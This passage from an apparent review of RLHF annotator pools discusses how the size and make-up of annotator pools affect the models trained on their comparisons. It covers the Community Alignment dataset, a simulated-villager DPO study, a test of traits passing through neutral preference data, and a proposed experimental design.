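Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect the Community Alignment dataset. On the opening turn of each conversation, annotators saw three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. The February 2026 version contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, more than the 2025 release. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If the correlation between one annotator's judgments (ρ) is 0.1, the dataset is equivalent to about 32,000 independent judgments, compared with about 400 for InstructGPT's 40 annotators.

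### Five thousand simulated villagers

Simulated annotators would make it easier to compare pools, since a researcher can create as many as needed and knows all their traits. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 "villagers" with personality scores and with ages, education, incomes and other traits that follow US census figures. A language model played each villager. Given the villager's profile and one of ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or quarrelling with friends, it wrote one option the villager would agree with and one they would reject.

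This produced 50,000 comparisons, which the researchers pooled to train a Llama 3 model using DPO with a β of 0.1. A compressed copy of the same Llama model then scored, from 0 to 1, how close the answers before and after training were to what each villager had chosen.

Berber and Oğuztüzün's regression implies that training moved answers about money and work about 0.03 closer to the villagers' choices, but moved answers about relationships about 0.05 further away. They describe this as a smaller benefit for social problems, though the figures imply that training made those answers worse. Their regression table also shows villagers rating social problems 0.145 points less bothersome on a five-point scale, whereas their text says villagers were already more bothered by these problems, which would compound the disadvantage.

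The second main result is that more educated villagers gained more. The gain rises by 0.0008 with each step up in education, so it is about 0.006 larger at the highest of nine levels than at the lowest. For relationship problems alone, the difference is about 0.015. With 50,000 observations, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but it would be hard to notice. Age and income made no significant difference in the main analysis.

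The study does not test narrow pools, because the researchers trained one model on all the villagers together and never changed their number or make-up. Adding villagers might not have added more views, since one language model played them all. The education pattern persisted when the researchers removed or shuffled the profiles that the judge saw. This rules out the judge's reaction to the profiles as the cause, but the simulation may still have given educated villagers preferences closer to the model's own. The researchers list a comparison with real people's preferences as future work.

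### Traits that pass through neutral content

Annotators' backgrounds might also affect a model through judgments unrelated to their opinions. Researchers at Anthropic showed that a language model can pick up another model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other model wrote. Preference comparisons could carry annotators' traits in a similar way, so that an American's choices between two recipes might make a model's political views slightly more American.

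Two Stanford University researchers tested this and reported the results in an unreviewed online forum post. They used PRISM participants from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, and kept only the conversations with no set theme. They trained four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for each country, on about 600 comparisons each, using DPO with β at 0.1. They then compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in the four countries.

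No copy was reliably closer to the opinions of its own country. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions of answers, the American and British copies scored about 0.02 higher on their own country's opinions than on others', and the Chilean and Mexican copies scored slightly lower on theirs. The confidence intervals for all four differences included zero. Every copy matched American and British opinions best, wherever its annotators lived, so this tendency probably came from the original model.

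The researchers also looked for differences in style between the American and British copies. Three of 22 features differed reliably, all by small amounts. For example, the American copy used more colons and the British one asked more questions. A classifier that used these features to tell the two copies apart was right 53% of the time, which is no better than chance given how much its accuracy varied between tests.

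The result is weak evidence that traits do not pass through neutral content, because the model was tiny, there were only 600 comparisons, and a leaning from the model's pretraining text could easily hide a small effect.

Ali and colleagues also found no sign that differences between groups' ratings of one quality affected other qualities. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. However, training on everybody's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on ratings of emotional awareness did. If training on one quality changes another, differences between groups probably carry over too, though they may be too small for these experiments to detect.

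### Size and make-up have not been separated

None of the studies described here varied the size and make-up of an annotator pool independently and then trained a chatbot on the result. The comparison between women and men changed the make-up and held the number of ratings fixed. The Community Alignment experiments changed the answers that judges compared. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of crowdworkers from 10 to 100, but they trained controllers for simulated bodies. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the share of a minority in their work on group-aware reward training, but their annotators were simulated. PRISM's welfare experiment changed both size and make-up, but its groups chose between models that were already trained.

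A proper test would need both small and large pools, with representative and skewed versions of each. Every pool would judge the same answers to the same prompts and supply the same number of comparisons, and the reference model and β would stay fixed. The researcher would have to draw several pools of each kind, because a single pool of 40 might be unusual by chance. People outside the pools would then judge the trained models. If sampling error works in training as it does in polls, the models from small representative pools should differ from one another but be right on average, while those from large skewed pools should resemble one another and share the same bias.

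Community Alignment would allow a small version of this test without new data, because it identifies each annotator and many people judged the same prompts. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, so 40 annotators supply about 2,700. A researcher could compare these with 2,700 from 400 people, or from 40 people in one country. A company would use far more, but 2,700 is still several times the 690 or fewer ratings with which Ali and colleagues found a difference between models trained on Black and White participants' judgments.
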